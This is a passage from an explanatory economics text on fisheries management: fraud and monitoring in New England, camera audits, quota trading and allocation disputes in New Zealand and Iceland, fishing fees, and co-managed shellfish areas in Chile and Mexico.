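NOAA then recalculated the sector's quota as if it had known the true catch all along. It used satellite tracking to estimate where the boats had caught their cod and yellowtail flounder. By the end of the 2016 fishing year, the sector had exceeded its quota by 218,682 pounds of witch flounder (grey sole), 115,789 pounds of plaice, and smaller amounts of yellowtail flounder and cod. Unused quota from 2017 covered all of the excess except 72,224 pounds of witch flounder, according to the Federal Register's *2018 Sector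 Operations Plans and Allocation of Northeast Multispecies Annual Catch Entitlements* (2018). Most of the sector's permits moved to another sector, where Rafael's permits could not be used for groundfish until he sold them.

### When cheating pays

If a cheat's own future losses are negligible, the condition for catch shares reduces to comparing the gain G with the penalty P times the chance of getting caught, d. Cheating pays on average when

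G > dP

Rafael's fine, forfeited boats and civil penalty came to about $5.5 million. His gain from cheating depends on whether he could have bought enough quota. If he could have bought it at $1 a pound, he saved about $780,000. If none was available, he gained up to the $1.68 million that the hidden fish were worth when he sold them, minus the cost of catching them. On these figures, cheating paid if his chance of getting caught was below about 14% in the first case, or up to 31% in the second. Prison and the forced sale of his business lower both thresholds. But by his own account he had run similar schemes for over thirty years, and he may have thought the risk was tiny.

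If his chance of being caught was 1%, the penalty would have had to exceed $78 million to deter him, even with the smaller gain. The judge had found $30 million in forfeited boats excessive. When courts limit penalties in this way, better detection has to provide most of the deterrence.

Putting observers on 14% of trips does not make d equal to 14%, because the crew knows when one is aboard. A captain can follow the rules on those trips and cheat on the other 86%, where the chance of getting caught may be close to zero. Rafael told the undercover agents that his opportunity came when the dockside inspector left.

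### Fishing with an observer aboard

Honest crews may also behave differently when someone is watching. In 2019 the NOAA economist Chad Demarest compared New England trips that the same boats made with and without an observer. On observed trips, boats tended to stay out less time, keep less fish and earn less. He compared each boat with itself, so these differences can't simply be the result of observers going out with smaller boats.

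The difference means that observed trips are a poor guide to the rest, though it doesn't prove that crews were breaking the law, since a captain might prefer a short trip with a stranger aboard. Suppose crews discard 20 pounds of cod on an observed trip and 100 pounds on an unobserved one. If observers cover 15 of 100 trips, NOAA's method gives total discards of 2,000 pounds, while the true figure is 8,800. Raising coverage to 30 trips would leave the estimate at 2,000 pounds, because crews would still discard only 20 pounds on each observed trip.

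Observing every trip solves this problem. NOAA raised its target for the share of trips monitored to 40% in 2021 (NOAA Fisheries, 2021) and to 99% in 2022, then cut it to 80% partway through that year. It later set preliminary targets of 100% for 2024 and 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *2026 Fish Quotas Locked In* (2026). The federal government has reimbursed sectors for monitoring, so coverage depends partly on how much money Congress provides.

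### From false landings to the wrong cap

Scientists use catch records to work out how productive a stock is. In simplified form, next year's stock equals this year's stock plus growth minus the catch. If surveys show that a stock of plaice has fallen from 1,000 tonnes to 900, and boats report a catch of 100 tonnes, the stock seems not to have grown. But if the boats actually caught 200 tonnes, the stock grew by 100, and scientists relying on the reported catch will underestimate how much plaice the fleet can safely catch. The resulting cap may be needlessly low, which gives crews another reason to cheat.

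Reporting the plaice as haddock causes the opposite error in the haddock assessment. Suppose the haddock stock stays at 1,000 tonnes while boats report catching 200 tonnes of haddock a year, of which 100 are really plaice. Haddock growth then appears to be 200 tonnes a year when it is only 100. If regulators set the cap at 200 tonnes and boats catch that much haddock, the stock will shrink by 100 tonnes in the first year.

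Real assessments track fish by age, but they too depend on catch records. Young wrote that Rafael's false reports had made it harder for regulators to set the right quota. No one has shown how large the effect was. The 355 tonnes he misreported were spread over four years and several species, and the excess that NOAA counted against his sector was mostly flatfish, so his fraud can't explain much of the decline in cod.

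Cod remain in very poor condition. Regulators long treated New England cod as two stocks, but scientists now recognize four. The table shows the stocks' condition in the 2024 assessments, as reported by CLF (2026), biological targets from the Federal Register's *Northeast Multispecies Fishery; Amendment 25 (Revised)* (2026), and NOAA Fisheries' catch limits for the fishing year that began in May 2026.

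| Cod stock | Target stock (tonnes) | Actual stock, % of target | Maximum sustainable yield (tonnes) | 2026 catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Gulf of Maine | 62,677 | 3% | 11,271 | 436 |
| Southern New England | 11,258 | 3% | 1,317 | 34 |
| Eastern Gulf of Maine | 2,184 | 12% | 476 | 37 |
| Georges Bank | 8,290 | 32% | 1,930 | 101 (US share) |

Cheating is only one possible cause. Some projections for Georges Bank cod show little chance of recovery even without fishing, because so many fish die from other causes, perhaps including warmer water and predators. But unreported catch can look like natural deaths in an assessment, so poor records make it harder to tell how much of the problem is overfishing.

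### British Columbia's camera audit

Since 2006, British Columbia has required monitoring on every trip by hook-and-line groundfish boats, and most of them comply by using cameras. Sensors and satellite positioning record when and where the crew hauls in its gear. The captain records the catch in a logbook, and an independent company checks the landings at the dock.

After the trip, reviewers pick about 10% of the hauls at random, count the fish on the video and compare their counts with the logbook. If the two agree closely enough, the logbook becomes the official record of the catch. If not, the reviewers can review all the footage, and the fisher pays for the extra work. Fishers also pay most of the program's regular costs. Reviewing a sample costs much less than reviewing everything, and cameras generally cost less than sending an observer on every trip.

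A captain doesn't know which hauls the reviewers will pick. If they review each haul with a probability of 10% and always notice a false entry, someone who falsifies k hauls gets caught with probability

1 − 0.9^k

The chance is 10% for one haul, 65% for ten and 90% for 22. The audit therefore discourages false entries even for hauls that nobody reviews, whereas New England's observers had little influence on trips they didn't join.

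Cameras also show where a boat was fishing, and independent dockside checks make it harder for an owner to relabel the catch afterward. But cameras work best when fish come up on a line one at a time. A trawl net can empty thousands of fish onto the deck at once, which makes each species much harder to count on video. British Columbia's trawlers carried human observers on every trip until the pandemic, when they switched to cameras.

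### New Zealand's disputed catch

New Zealand has managed its main fisheries with tradable quotas since 1986. In a 2016 study, Glenn Simmons and colleagues reconstructed the country's catch from 1950 to 2010 using official statistics, other records and interviews with people in the industry. They estimated that the total catch was 2.7 times what New Zealand had reported to the FAO, and 2.1 times for the years after the quota system began. Much of the difference was fish that crews had thrown overboard or failed to report.

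The fisheries ministry rejected the estimate, objecting that it relied on anonymous interviews and applied what people said about some boats to whole fleets. These are serious objections, because people who agree to talk about illegal dumping may have seen more of it than most. But the ministry had its own evidence of dumping. In an earlier investigation, cameras had recorded apparently illegal discards on five of the six boats monitored, and the ministry had prosecuted no one. An independent review later criticized how it had reached that decision.

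New Zealand began putting cameras on much of its inshore fleet in 2023. The next year, the government compared what boats had reported before and after the cameras arrived. Reported fish discards had risen by 46%, reported albatross captures were about three and a half times as high, and reported dolphin captures were nearly seven times as high. Most likely, crews had previously left a lot out of their reports. This supports Simmons and colleagues' claim that catches were underreported, but not their estimate of how much, since a 46% rise in discards is much smaller than a doubling of the total catch.

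Quotas limited the real catch in these fisheries only when someone independent of the boat's owner could check what happened on any given trip.

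## Quota trading in New Zealand and Iceland

Once regulators can reliably count each boat's catch, they can also let owners trade the right to catch fish. New Zealand has allowed this in its main fisheries since 1986. Iceland gave its cod boats individual quotas in 1984 and made quotas fully tradable in most of its fisheries in 1991. Both countries have gained from trading but have had long disputes over who deserved the first quotas.

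### How leasing and selling work

Suppose fish sell for $1,000 a ton. One fisher holds quota for a ton and would spend $800 catching it. A second fisher could catch the same ton for $500 but has no quota. If the first fisher catches the ton, the profit is $200. If the first leases the quota to the second for $350, the second makes $150 after paying for the lease, and each is $150 better off. Any lease price between $200 and $500 would benefit both, and their combined gain would always be $300, the difference between their costs.

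The boats take one ton from the sea whether or not the quota is traded. Trading affects who catches the fish and at what cost, while the cap determines how many stay in the water.

With more boats, competition narrows the range of possible lease prices. Suppose there is quota for three tons, and four boats can each catch one ton, at costs of $500, $600, $700 and $800. The three boats with the lowest costs end up with the quota, no matter who held it at first. The lease price settles between $200, the most the fourth boat could pay without losing money, and $300, the most the third could. In a large market, the lease price equals the price of fish minus the cost of catching the last ton.

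A sale transfers the right permanently, so its price depends on what the quota will earn in later years. If λ is the yearly lease price, i the interest rate and g the rate at which buyers expect λ to grow, quota sells for about

λ/(i − g)

If a ton of quota leases for $200 a year and the interest rate is 5%, it sells for $4,000 when buyers expect the lease price to stay flat and about $6,700 when they expect it to rise 2% a year. Quota for a depleted stock can therefore be expensive if buyers think the fish will recover.

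Nets also bring up fish that the crew didn't plan to catch. New Zealand's original rules gave boats 30 days after landing to find quota for these fish, and let quota owners borrow up to 10% from the next year's quota. A boat that still lacked quota could pay the government a charge called the deemed value. If this charge is too low, boats will fish without quota, and if it is too high, crews will throw the extra fish overboard.

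Trades have to stay within one stock. A boat can't use snapper quota from one region to fish for snapper in another, so New Zealand had 275 separate quota markets by 2000. The restriction rules out some profitable trades, but it stops owners from moving their catch from a healthy stock to a depleted one.

### New Zealand's quota markets

In *Fishing quota markets*, Newell, Sanchirico and Kerr (2005) found plenty of trading in New Zealand's economically important quota markets. They studied 15 years of records from more than 150 markets, covering 33 species, to test critics' doubts that fishers could find trading partners easily enough or keep their quotas matched to unpredictable catches.

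In a working paper of the same title, Newell, Sanchirico and Kerr (2002) report that quota owners had made about 140,000 leases and 23,000 sales by 2000. In the typical market, the share of quota leased out rose from 9% in 1987 to 44% in 2000. Brokers usually charged 1–3% of the price, less than New Zealand's real estate agents.

Prices also became more consistent. If two identical tons of quota sell for very different amounts in the same month, some traders are badly informed. In 1987, sale prices differed from the month's mean for the same quota by an average of 25%, but by 2000 the difference had fallen to 5%. For leases it fell only from 35% to 25%, perhaps because leases differ in length and other terms.

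Quota prices rose with the price of fish and fell as fishing got more expensive, as they should if they reflect expected profit. Owners also seem to have compared quota with other investments. The yearly lease price fell from 13% of the sale price to 7%, while the after-inflation interest rate on government bills fell from 10% to about 4%.

Newell and colleagues tested whether fishing had become more profitable by tracking changes in quota prices, controlling for fish prices, fuel and other costs, and the state of the economy. They separated the stocks whose caps the government had cut sharply at the start from the rest.

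| Stocks | Typical fall in number of owners | Yearly rise in lease price | Yearly rise in sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large initial cuts to the cap | 38% | 4% | 9% |
| Others | 12% | 0.8% | 5% |

The larger rise in the first row could come from trading, as owners of boats that were expensive to run sold their quota to owners of cheaper ones, or from the lower caps, because fish are cheaper to catch when there are more of them. The comparison can't separate the two. Falling interest rates also explain part of the rise in sale prices. The researchers had no data on individual boats' costs, so they could not check directly whether quota had moved to the cheapest boats. Their evidence that the markets worked is strong, but it doesn't show how much money trading saved.

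### Icelandic cod under loose and tight caps

Iceland's cod quotas did not protect the fish at first. The government often set the cap above what its scientists advised, and boats caught more than the cap allowed. Small boats were exempt from the quotas, and until 1990 many others could choose a limit on fishing days instead. The cod catch fell from almost 400,000 tonnes in 1987 to about 170,000 in 1995 as the stock shrank.

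In 1995 Iceland adopted a formula for its cap on the cod catch, which it later tightened. The current version averages last year's cap with 20% of the estimated weight of all cod aged four or older. If last year's cap was 200,000 tonnes and the estimate is 900,000, the new cap is 190,000. The change was painful, as the government cut the cap from 193,000 tonnes to 130,000 in 2007.

Iceland's spawning stock of cod has more than doubled since the early 1990s. Scientists advised a catch of 201,674 tonnes for the 2026–27 season, down 1% from the year before, according to Skessuhorn's *Ráðgjöf dregst saman fyrir helstu nytjastofna* (2026). *Hafró leggur til minni þorskkvóta en mikla aukningu í loðnu* (Sæmundsson, 2026) confirms that this advice follows the government's formula. Boats could trade quota both while the stock was shrinking and while it was growing, so the tighter cap explains the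 recovery better than trading does.

The effects of trading are easier to see in the size of the fleet. Iceland had more than 100 trawlers around 1990 and fewer than half as many by the late 2010s. Larger boats and better equipment account for some of the decline, but owners could also make money by selling their quota and leaving the fishery.

Iceland's fee on catches gives a rough idea of the surplus. Stjórnartíðindi's *Auglýsing um veiðigjald 2026* (2025) lists the 2026 fee on cod as 50.79 krónur a kilogram. By law the fee is 33% of estimated profit, reduced for that year to 85% of that amount, so the official estimate of profit must be about 180 krónur a kilogram. That is around 40% of the average cod price of 447.72 krónur in the Directorate of Fisheries' *Calculation of average price of the fisheries resource rent* (2025). Gordon's model predicts a surplus of zero under open access.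 But the larger stock also contributed to this profit, so not all of it can be attributed to trading.

### Who received the first quotas

Iceland gave its first cod quotas for free to the owners of boats that had fished in the previous three years. Those owners could later lease or sell their quotas, and newcomers had to pay them.

Two fishermen, Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson, challenged this. They had a boat and a fishing license but no quota of their own, and they found leasing quota ruinously expensive. In 2001 they told the government that they would fish without quota, and they did. After Icelandic courts convicted and fined them, they complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights.

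In October 2007 a majority of the committee found that Iceland had discriminated against the two men. It accepted that a country may limit fishing to protect its stocks, and that favoring active boats might have been reasonable as a temporary measure. But it objected that the 1990 law had made the privilege permanent, and that owners who stopped fishing could sell or lease their quota instead of returning it to the state for a fairer allocation. The committee asked Iceland to compensate the men and review its system.

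The decision had no direct legal force in Iceland, and a follow-up record by the UN Human Rights Committee (2008) listed the discussion as ongoing. Iceland opened a summer fishery to small boats without quota in 2009 but kept the quota system. Gylfason argues in *From Natural Resources to Human Rights* that the country could have avoided the problem by charging for access to the fish, as an economist had recommended in 1975.

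The main objection to New Zealand's quota system came from Māori. The English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi guaranteed them possession of their fisheries. When New Zealand based its quotas on recent catches, it left out many part-time Māori fishers who had lost their permits a few years earlier. In 1987 the High Court stopped the government from issuing more quota until it dealt with the Māori claim.

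The government promised Māori 10% of existing quota in 1989. In a final 1992 settlement, it also paid NZ$150 million toward a half share in Sealord, one of the country's largest fishing companies, and promised 20% of the quota for any species it added to the system. In return, Māori gave up further claims to commercial fishing. Tribes then argued for 12 years about whether to divide the assets by population or by length of coastline. A 2004 law used both and generally allows tribes to sell settlement quota only to other Māori groups.

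Defenders of free allocation can point out that trading still works under it. In the example with four boats, the same three end up fishing no matter who got the quota first. Free quota also compensates people who had invested in boats before the government restricted their use, and makes them more willing to accept a lower cap. Several members of the UN committee dissented on similar grounds, accepting that Iceland had balanced the fishermen's interests against the need for a stable system.

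These arguments support giving fishers something, but not necessarily all of the quota forever. Compensation can also become expensive. New Zealand first issued quota in fixed tonnages, so it had to buy quota back to reduce the catch. According to Newell and colleagues, it paid NZ$45 million for 15,000 tons and faced spending another NZ$100 million. In 1990 it redefined quota as a percentage of the cap, which shifted the risk of future cuts to quota owners. Free quota also rewards lobbying. *Method to analyse welfare effect of transferable quotas in an open economy* (Hamaguchi, 2022) presents a theoretical model in which firms use up labor competing for a larger allocation.

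### Concentration and leased quota

Trading saves money partly by reducing the number of boats and owners, which many fishing towns see as a loss. The number of quota owners in New Zealand fell from about 1,800 in 1990 to 1,100 in 2000, though about 90 new owners joined each year. In Iceland, the ten largest companies held more than half of all quota by value around 2020.

Icelandic law limits a company and its subsidiaries to 12% of the cod quota and 12% of all quota by value. The limit has been weaker than it looks, because the law long counted two companies' quotas together only if one company controlled the other. Samherji, one of the largest fishing companies, could therefore own about a third of another large company without the two companies' quotas being counted together.

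When a company moves its quota elsewhere, the town it leaves can lose its main employer. Iceland therefore sets aside part of the cap, mostly to support coastal communities. Skessuhorn's *Ráðherra boðar heildar endurskoðun byggðakvótans* (2026) reports that the amount set aside fell by 1,210 tonnes, or 5.8%, for the 2026–27 season because the caps for haddock and other species had fallen. The minister responsible has announced a full review of the community quotas.

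Leasing can also reduce the pay of crews, who usually earn a share of the catch. A crew with a 40% share would get $400 from a ton of fish worth $1,000, but only $260 if the boat's owner first deducts $350 for leased quota. Icelandic crews went on strike several times in the 1990s, partly over such deductions. Evelyn Pinkerton and Danielle Edwards found that boats in British Columbia's halibut fishery leased 79% of the quota in 2006 and paid roughly 70% of the fish's sale price in lease fees.

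Economists reply that an owner who uses his own quota also pays for it, since he gives up the $350 he could have earned by leasing it out. They are right about the cost, but that doesn't help the crew. Trading can make a fishery more profitable while leaving the people who fish with less of the money.

### Iceland's fight over fishing fees

A fee lets the public share in the surplus without taking back anyone's quota. Iceland has charged one for years, but the government concluded that companies were paying too little. Many own both boats and processing plants, and they sell fish to their own plants at below-market prices. A 2025 law based the fee on market prices instead.

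Iceland Monitor's *Revised Fishing Fee Bill introduced in Parliament* (2025) reports that the government raised the exemptions in its fishing fee bill after municipalities and small operators objected to the first draft. Parliament then debated the bill for 160 hours, the longest debate in its history, and passed it by 34 votes to 23. WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country* reports that the government expected the law to raise up to 10 billion krónur a year on top of the 10.2 billion it already collected.

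The government said companies would keep 67% of their profit from fishing. The industry association said the state would take more than 70%. They measure profit differently, which could explain much of the gap. Suppose it costs 270 krónur to catch a kilogram of cod that is worth 450 on the market, and the boat sells it to its owner's plant for 350. The government calculates a profit of 180 krónur and charges about 60. On the boat's books the profit is only 80, so the same fee takes three quarters of it. The government's measure is closer to what the right to fish is worth, because it includes the 100 krónur that the plant keeps.

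The effect on people who bought their quota is harder to defend. If quota sells for $4,000 a ton because it earns $200 a year, a new fee that takes a third of those earnings lowers its value to about $2,700. The loss falls on whoever owns the quota when the fee is introduced, including someone who bought it at full price the year before. The original recipient may have already sold it and kept the whole $4,000. Charging the fee from the start would have avoided this.

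Companies also complain about uncertainty. In October 2026 the head of Brim, a large fishing company, said that fees had fallen that year, but that nobody dared to invest because the formula was so unpredictable (reported in Gunnarsson 2026, *Veiðigjöldin lækkað en ekki hækkað á þessu ári*). Yet every boat pays the same fee per kilogram of a given species, so a company that lowers its own costs keeps nearly all of the savings. The fee itself therefore does little to discourage investment in cutting costs, though frequent changes to it might.

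### Quota held by groups

Another way to share the surplus is to give quota to a community. In 1992, as the United States prepared to divide up the Bering Sea fisheries, Alaskan villages feared that the existing industrial fleet would get everything. Congress created Community Development Quotas, which reserve about 10% of the cap in each major fishery for 65 small, mostly Indigenous communities.

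Six nonprofit organizations hold these quotas, and every community is represented on a board. The nonprofits can't sell the quotas, but they can lease out each year's catch or invest in fishing companies. They have used the income for harbors, boat loans and scholarships. By 2016 the yearly catch under the program was worth $120 million.

Berman (2024), in *Long-term effects of group rights to fisheries*, used census and survey records from 1990 to 2016 to measure how this affected residents. The study uses difference-in-differences, as did the comparison of 39 American fisheries. Its controls were similar nearby villages that were ineligible, mostly because they were too far from the Bering Sea.

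Household income rose by an estimated 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 26%. Individual earnings rose by an estimated 47%, but the interval runs from 6% to 104%, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The odds of living in poverty fell by 18%. Education did not improve, even though most of the organizations offered scholarships, and the use of Indigenous languages at home did not change significantly.

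The eligible villages were poorer in 1990 and had mostly caught up by the 2000s. Some of that might have happened anyway, and with only one survey from before the program, the study can't show whether the gap was already closing. The study is good evidence that a valuable share of a fishery can help poor communities. But the ineligible villages received no quota, so it doesn't show that the eligible villages gained more than they would have from individual quotas of the same value.

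Groups can also solve problems that are hard for individual quota owners, such as rare species that turn up unpredictably in nets. A boat with too little quota for them may have to stop fishing. Suppose ten boats each have quota for one ton of a rare fish, and each has a 10% chance of accidentally catching three tons in a season. Alone, each boat has a 10% chance of having to stop. If they pool their quota, they can cover three accidents, and the chance of four or more is about 1%.

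But pooling gives each crew less reason to be careful, because the others share its losses. If each boat's chance of an accident doubles from 10% to 20%, the chance that the pool runs out rises to 12%, and the boats would have been better off staying careful and not pooling. *Collective Rights–Based Fishery Management* (Holland, 2018) describes how real pools deal with this. One on the US West Coast uses deductibles and penalties, much as an insurer does, and restricts where members fish.

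An Alaskan example shows why such rules matter. In 1995 some trawler owners began sharing information about where they were accidentally catching halibut, because the whole fleet had to stop fishing when it reached its halibut limit. Crews often ignored this information near the end of the season. In 2011 regulators gave two cooperatives secure shares of both the target fish and the halibut limit, and the cooperatives could fine their members. Halibut deaths then stayed well below the limit.

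Owners of individual quotas may also form groups. In New Zealand, the owners of half the quota in a fishery can make rules for everyone in it and charge them for research. One group got the government to ban bottom trawling in more than a quarter of the country's waters, although critics noted that hardly anyone fished there.

Most of Holland's examples are successes, and some are based on what participants told him, so they don't show how often groups fail. He concludes that successful groups generally have members with similar interests, or contracts backed by monitoring and penalties. New England's Sector IX also had a contract, but its most powerful member controlled the monitoring.

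Quota trading lowered the cost of fishing where the catch limit was enforced and quota owners could easily find trading partners. But public acceptance depended on whether people without quota also got a share of its value.

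## Co-management of shellfish in Chile and Mexico

Snails and scallops mostly stay where they are, so a group can hold rights to a piece of seabed and look after whatever lives there, rather than hold shares in free-swimming fish as Alaska's villages and New Zealand's quota owners do. Chile has built a national system of such areas, which the government and fishers' associations manage together. A group of Mexican divers tried something similar on their own.

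The loco is a large sea snail that Chilean divers collect from the rocks. Until the mid-1970s they landed 3,000–6,000 tonnes a year, mostly for Chileans to eat. Then Chile's military government opened the country to trade, Asian demand grew, and thousands of divers began moving along the coast in search of snails, often fighting with the locals. Landings peaked at 24,800 tonnes in 1980, according to Castilla and Gelcich's *Management of the loco (Concholepas concholepas) as a driver for self-governance*. Landings then fell sharply, and the government closed the fishery from 1989 to 1992.

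When the fishery reopened, Chile tried a national quota divided among individual divers. Gelcich, Hughes and colleagues (2010), in *Navigating transformations in governance of Chilean marine coastal resources*, report that the system was expensive to run and easy to get around. Divers traded snails and quota tickets illegally, and within five years catch rates were as low as before the closure.

Closing small areas of seabed to fishing was already working in three coves. Biologists had found in the 1980s that shellfish could recover within three to five years if people stopped taking them. In 1989, divers from Quintay agreed with scientists to stop fishing on about 52 hectares of seabed, and two other coves followed. Locos in these areas grew larger, and divers spent less time searching for them. The divers' national confederation pressed for exclusive fishing areas, and a 1991 law provided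 for them, but the first official one opened only in 1997.

### How an exclusive area works

An association of small-scale fishers chooses a piece of seabed and applies to Chile's national fisheries service. The service has 15 days to forward the application to the fisheries undersecretariat, according to Subpesca's *Consideraciones tecnicas para el ESBA y PMEA*. The association then needs a baseline survey and a management plan, which a consultant from an official list must prepare, according to the government website ChileAtiende. Once the government approves the plan, members can harvest the species it covers and exclude everyone else.

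The consultant samples the seabed to estimate how many animals live there and how big they are. The government typically allows the association to take 15–25% of the estimated stock. Suppose the samples average one loco for every two square meters, and the area has 20 hectares of suitable rock. The estimated stock would be 100,000 locos, and a 20% limit would let the association take 20,000. A new survey every year or two updates the limit.

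The limit applies to the association as a whole. Members decide together when to dive, whom to sell to and how to split the money, so they don't have to race each other for the catch. Many associations finish their harvest within a few weeks, and their members fish elsewhere or do other work for the rest of the year. *Potential Synergies between Nature-Based Tourism and Sustainable Use of Marine Resources* (Biggs, Amar and colleagues, 2016) puts the average area at about 100 hectares and its contribution at around 20% of an association's income.

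Associations pay for the surveys and, after the first few years, pay a small fee per hectare. They do most of the guarding, although the government is responsible for catching and punishing poachers.

### Stocks and catches inside and outside

Early comparisons favored the exclusive areas. At El Quisco in central Chile, locos were larger and more numerous inside the area than on nearby open grounds, and divers caught more for the same effort. But a later study in Chilean Patagonia found no improvement in the size, density or weight of shellfish.

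*Drivers and trends in catch of benthic resources in Chilean TURFs* (Beckensteiner, Scheld and colleagues, 2020) compared catches inside and outside management areas nationally, using 2015 records from 196 coves with 478 areas. It covered limpets, kelp and sea urchins, but not locos, which divers may legally take only inside the areas. Median catch rates were at least 75% higher inside. The difference was statistically clear for all three in catch per square kilometer, but only for limpets in catch per harvester.

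The stocks inside may have recovered, associations may have claimed the best grounds to begin with, or the divers they excluded may have depleted the rest. If recovery were the main reason, catches inside should have grown over time. Instead, the loco catch per square kilometer fell by 7.8% a year between 2000 and 2015, or about 70% in total. Beckensteiner and colleagues therefore think the best-supported explanation is that associations chose good grounds.

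A falling catch doesn't necessarily mean fewer snails, though. Farmed abalone from Asia had reduced demand for locos, so divers had less reason to collect them. Romero, Bularz and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Chilean TURFs achieve the sustainability of its fisheries?*, used surveys of the snails in 630 areas between 1998 and 2020 and found that their density since 2014 had been about 10% above the average for earlier years. Lower demand therefore probably explains much of the fall in catches.

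However, the average biological score fell from 63 in 2015 to 54 in 2019, on a scale from 33 to 100. This was just below the level that Romero and colleagues and fisheries officials had agreed to call acceptable. The weakest part of the score was an index that combines density with the animals' body condition, so the areas may be short of food. Heavy kelp harvesting could be contributing, since many of the other species depend on kelp.

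The surveys probably make the system look healthier than it is. Associations reported on at most 266 areas in any one year, and an association that gives up on its area stops reporting. If depleted areas are more likely to drop out, the average reported density can rise without any increase in the number of snails.

Exclusive rights also can't do much for a species whose numbers fluctuate naturally. In Tongoy Bay, a managed stock of surf clams collapsed because many clams died and few young ones replaced them.

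### Poaching and abandoned areas

Castilla and Gelcich cite a World Bank survey of 143 fishers, 65% of whom named theft by other fishers as the main problem with the areas. Beckensteiner and colleagues cite estimates that official records include only 14–30% of the locos that divers take, which would make the real catch about three to seven times the reported one.

Andreu-Cazenave, Subida and Fernandez (2017), in *Exploitation rates of two benthic resources across management regimes in central Chile*, looked for evidence of poaching by estimating the death rates of loco snails in exclusive areas, on open grounds and in a reserve where nobody may fish. Divers may not take locos from open grounds, so without poaching, locos there should die about as fast as in the reserve, but their death rate was 92% higher.

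Poaching also undermines the harvest limits, which assume there is none. In the example above, the association takes 20,000 of 100,000 locos. If poachers take another 20,000, the total harvest is 40% of the stock.

Keeping poachers out costs about the same whether locos are cheap or expensive. In 2004 a company formed by five associations sold 1.2 million locos for around $2 million, or $1.67 each. At that price, an association that harvests 20,000 locos brings in about $33,000. If surveys and guards cost $20,000, it clears $13,000. If the price drops to $1, it clears nothing, and its members would do better to abandon the area to poachers.

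Something similar seems to have happened in many places. Loco prices fell, consultants raised their fees, and many fishers told researchers that they lacked the time and money to keep watch. A 2017 study cited by Beckensteiner and colleagues found that about 40% of the areas were inactive or abandoned. The associations that kept reporting did better financially. Their revenue averaged about four times their costs between 2013 and 2018, down from six times in the previous decade, and then recovered.

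Divers who don't belong to an association have lost grounds they used to fish. Gelcich and colleagues describe the remaining open grounds as scarce and overexploited. Beckensteiner and colleagues found slightly lower kelp and sea urchin catches on open grounds near older exclusive areas, but geography, such as distance to a city, explained much more of the variation.

### The reserves at Puerto Peñasco

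Divers in Puerto Peñasco, a port in the northern Gulf of California, set up their own reserves without waiting for the government. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes how the reserves succeeded and then failed. Cudney-Bueno had worked with the divers for years, helping to run their meetings and leading the monitoring, so he knew the group unusually well but was not a neutral observer.

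The cooperative had 22 members, who mainly collected rock scallops and black murex snails. In 2002 they closed roughly 30% of their fishing grounds, including the waters around an offshore island and two places near the port. They also banned snail fishing during the breeding season and required every member to help with monitoring.

The cooperative could expel members or confiscate their boats, but it preferred to shame them. A diver who had seen someone cheat usually brought it up at a meeting without naming anyone, and the culprit assumed that others knew. This also protected the accuser, since the divers disliked informers as much as they disliked cheats. When someone had to make an accusation openly, an older, respected diver did it.

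Cheating was easy to notice. Anyone who takes a rock scallop leaves half of its shell attached to the reef, where the bright white inside stands out. People on shore could see boats in the coastal reserves, and a trip to the island required preparations that the whole port would hear about. In at least 2,000 fishing trips over two years, Cudney-Bueno and Basurto confirmed only 13 cases of poaching.

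By 2004 the shellfish had increased in both the reserves and the areas that remained open to fishing.

| Change after the reserves began | Reserves | Fished areas |
|---|---|---|
| Density of young rock scallops | up to +41% (coastal reserves) | +21% |
| Average weight of rock scallop meat | not measured | +20% |
| Average weight of black murex | +75% | +35% |

The density of young murex in the fished areas also more than tripled. Models of ocean currents suggested that larvae were drifting there from the reserves. With only two years of data and no similar coast without reserves for comparison, it's hard to rule out that these were good years for shellfish anyway. But the divers saw more animals and concluded that their rules were working, and over 85% of those interviewed reported benefits.

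News of the recovery spread, and in mid-2004 divers from more than 300 km away started fishing at the island. The cooperative had no legal right to stop them. Local fisheries officials and the navy had previously helped keep outsiders away because they were on good terms with the cooperative's divers, but by then a new official was in charge of the fisheries office and that help had ended. Members argued with the outsiders at least three times and considered using force, but decided the legal risk was too great.

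The members who knew the island best then began fishing there themselves. Shellfish numbers at the island fell by half in a month. In less than two months, every member had fished in the reserves at least once, and the fishing had spread to the coastal reserves, where no outsiders had come.

It made sense for each diver to join in. Suppose a scallop will be worth 1.5 times as much next year. Leaving it pays only if the diver has more than a two-thirds chance of collecting it then. Outsiders lowered that chance at the island. When members saw one another fishing there, they could no longer count on one another to leave the coastal reserves alone. They also expected the large catches from the island to lower prices, which gave them another reason to sell early.

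Shame had been an effective punishment because the divers had close ties, but once everyone had broken the rules, nobody wanted to accuse a friend or relative. Some stopped going to meetings because they wanted to avoid particular people. The cooperative held six meetings between June 2004 and December 2005, and only one had enough members present to make binding decisions.

In 2006 the Mexican government gave the cooperative exclusive rights to the rock scallops on its grounds, with a management plan and an annual catch limit. The divers resumed monitoring, and attendance at meetings recovered. This suggests that the lack of legal rights was an important reason for the earlier decline in cooperation, although the evidence covers the divers' behavior and not the number of scallops. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto also could not separate the effect of lacking legal rights from the effects of the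 change of official and the arrival of outsiders.

### What monitoring by neighbors requires

Guarding a fishery is itself a common-pool problem, because one person does the work and everyone benefits. Suppose chasing away a boat saves $1,100 worth of scallops. In a group of 22, each member's share is $50, which may be enough to justify an evening on patrol. In a group of 285, it is less than $4. Small groups can therefore rely on volunteers more easily than large ones.

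Stevens, Frank and Kramer (2015), in *Do Social Networks Influence Small-Scale Fishermen's Enforcement of Sea Tenure?*, found that voluntary enforcement declined between 2011 and 2012. They interviewed 285 fishers from four communities on Nicaragua's Pearl Lagoon in both years. Boats from another municipality were fishing there illegally, and the local authorities patrolled only after complaints. Fishers who had encountered outsiders in both years confronted or reported them less often in the second. The average fell in all four communities, although the change in one was not statistically significant. Fish prices had risen by 40–65% since 2010, which increased the incentive both to guard the fish and to steal them.

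Neighbors must also expect to keep dealing with one another for a long time. Some of the Puerto Peñasco divers had worked together since the late 1970s. A member who lost the others' trust could also lose their help, whereas someone from 300 km away had no reputation in the port to protect.

Catches have to be visible too. A neighbor can spot an empty scallop shell on a reef or a boat in a closed bay, but not a trawler's crew throwing cod overboard far out at sea. New England's sectors had a reason to watch their members but often couldn't.

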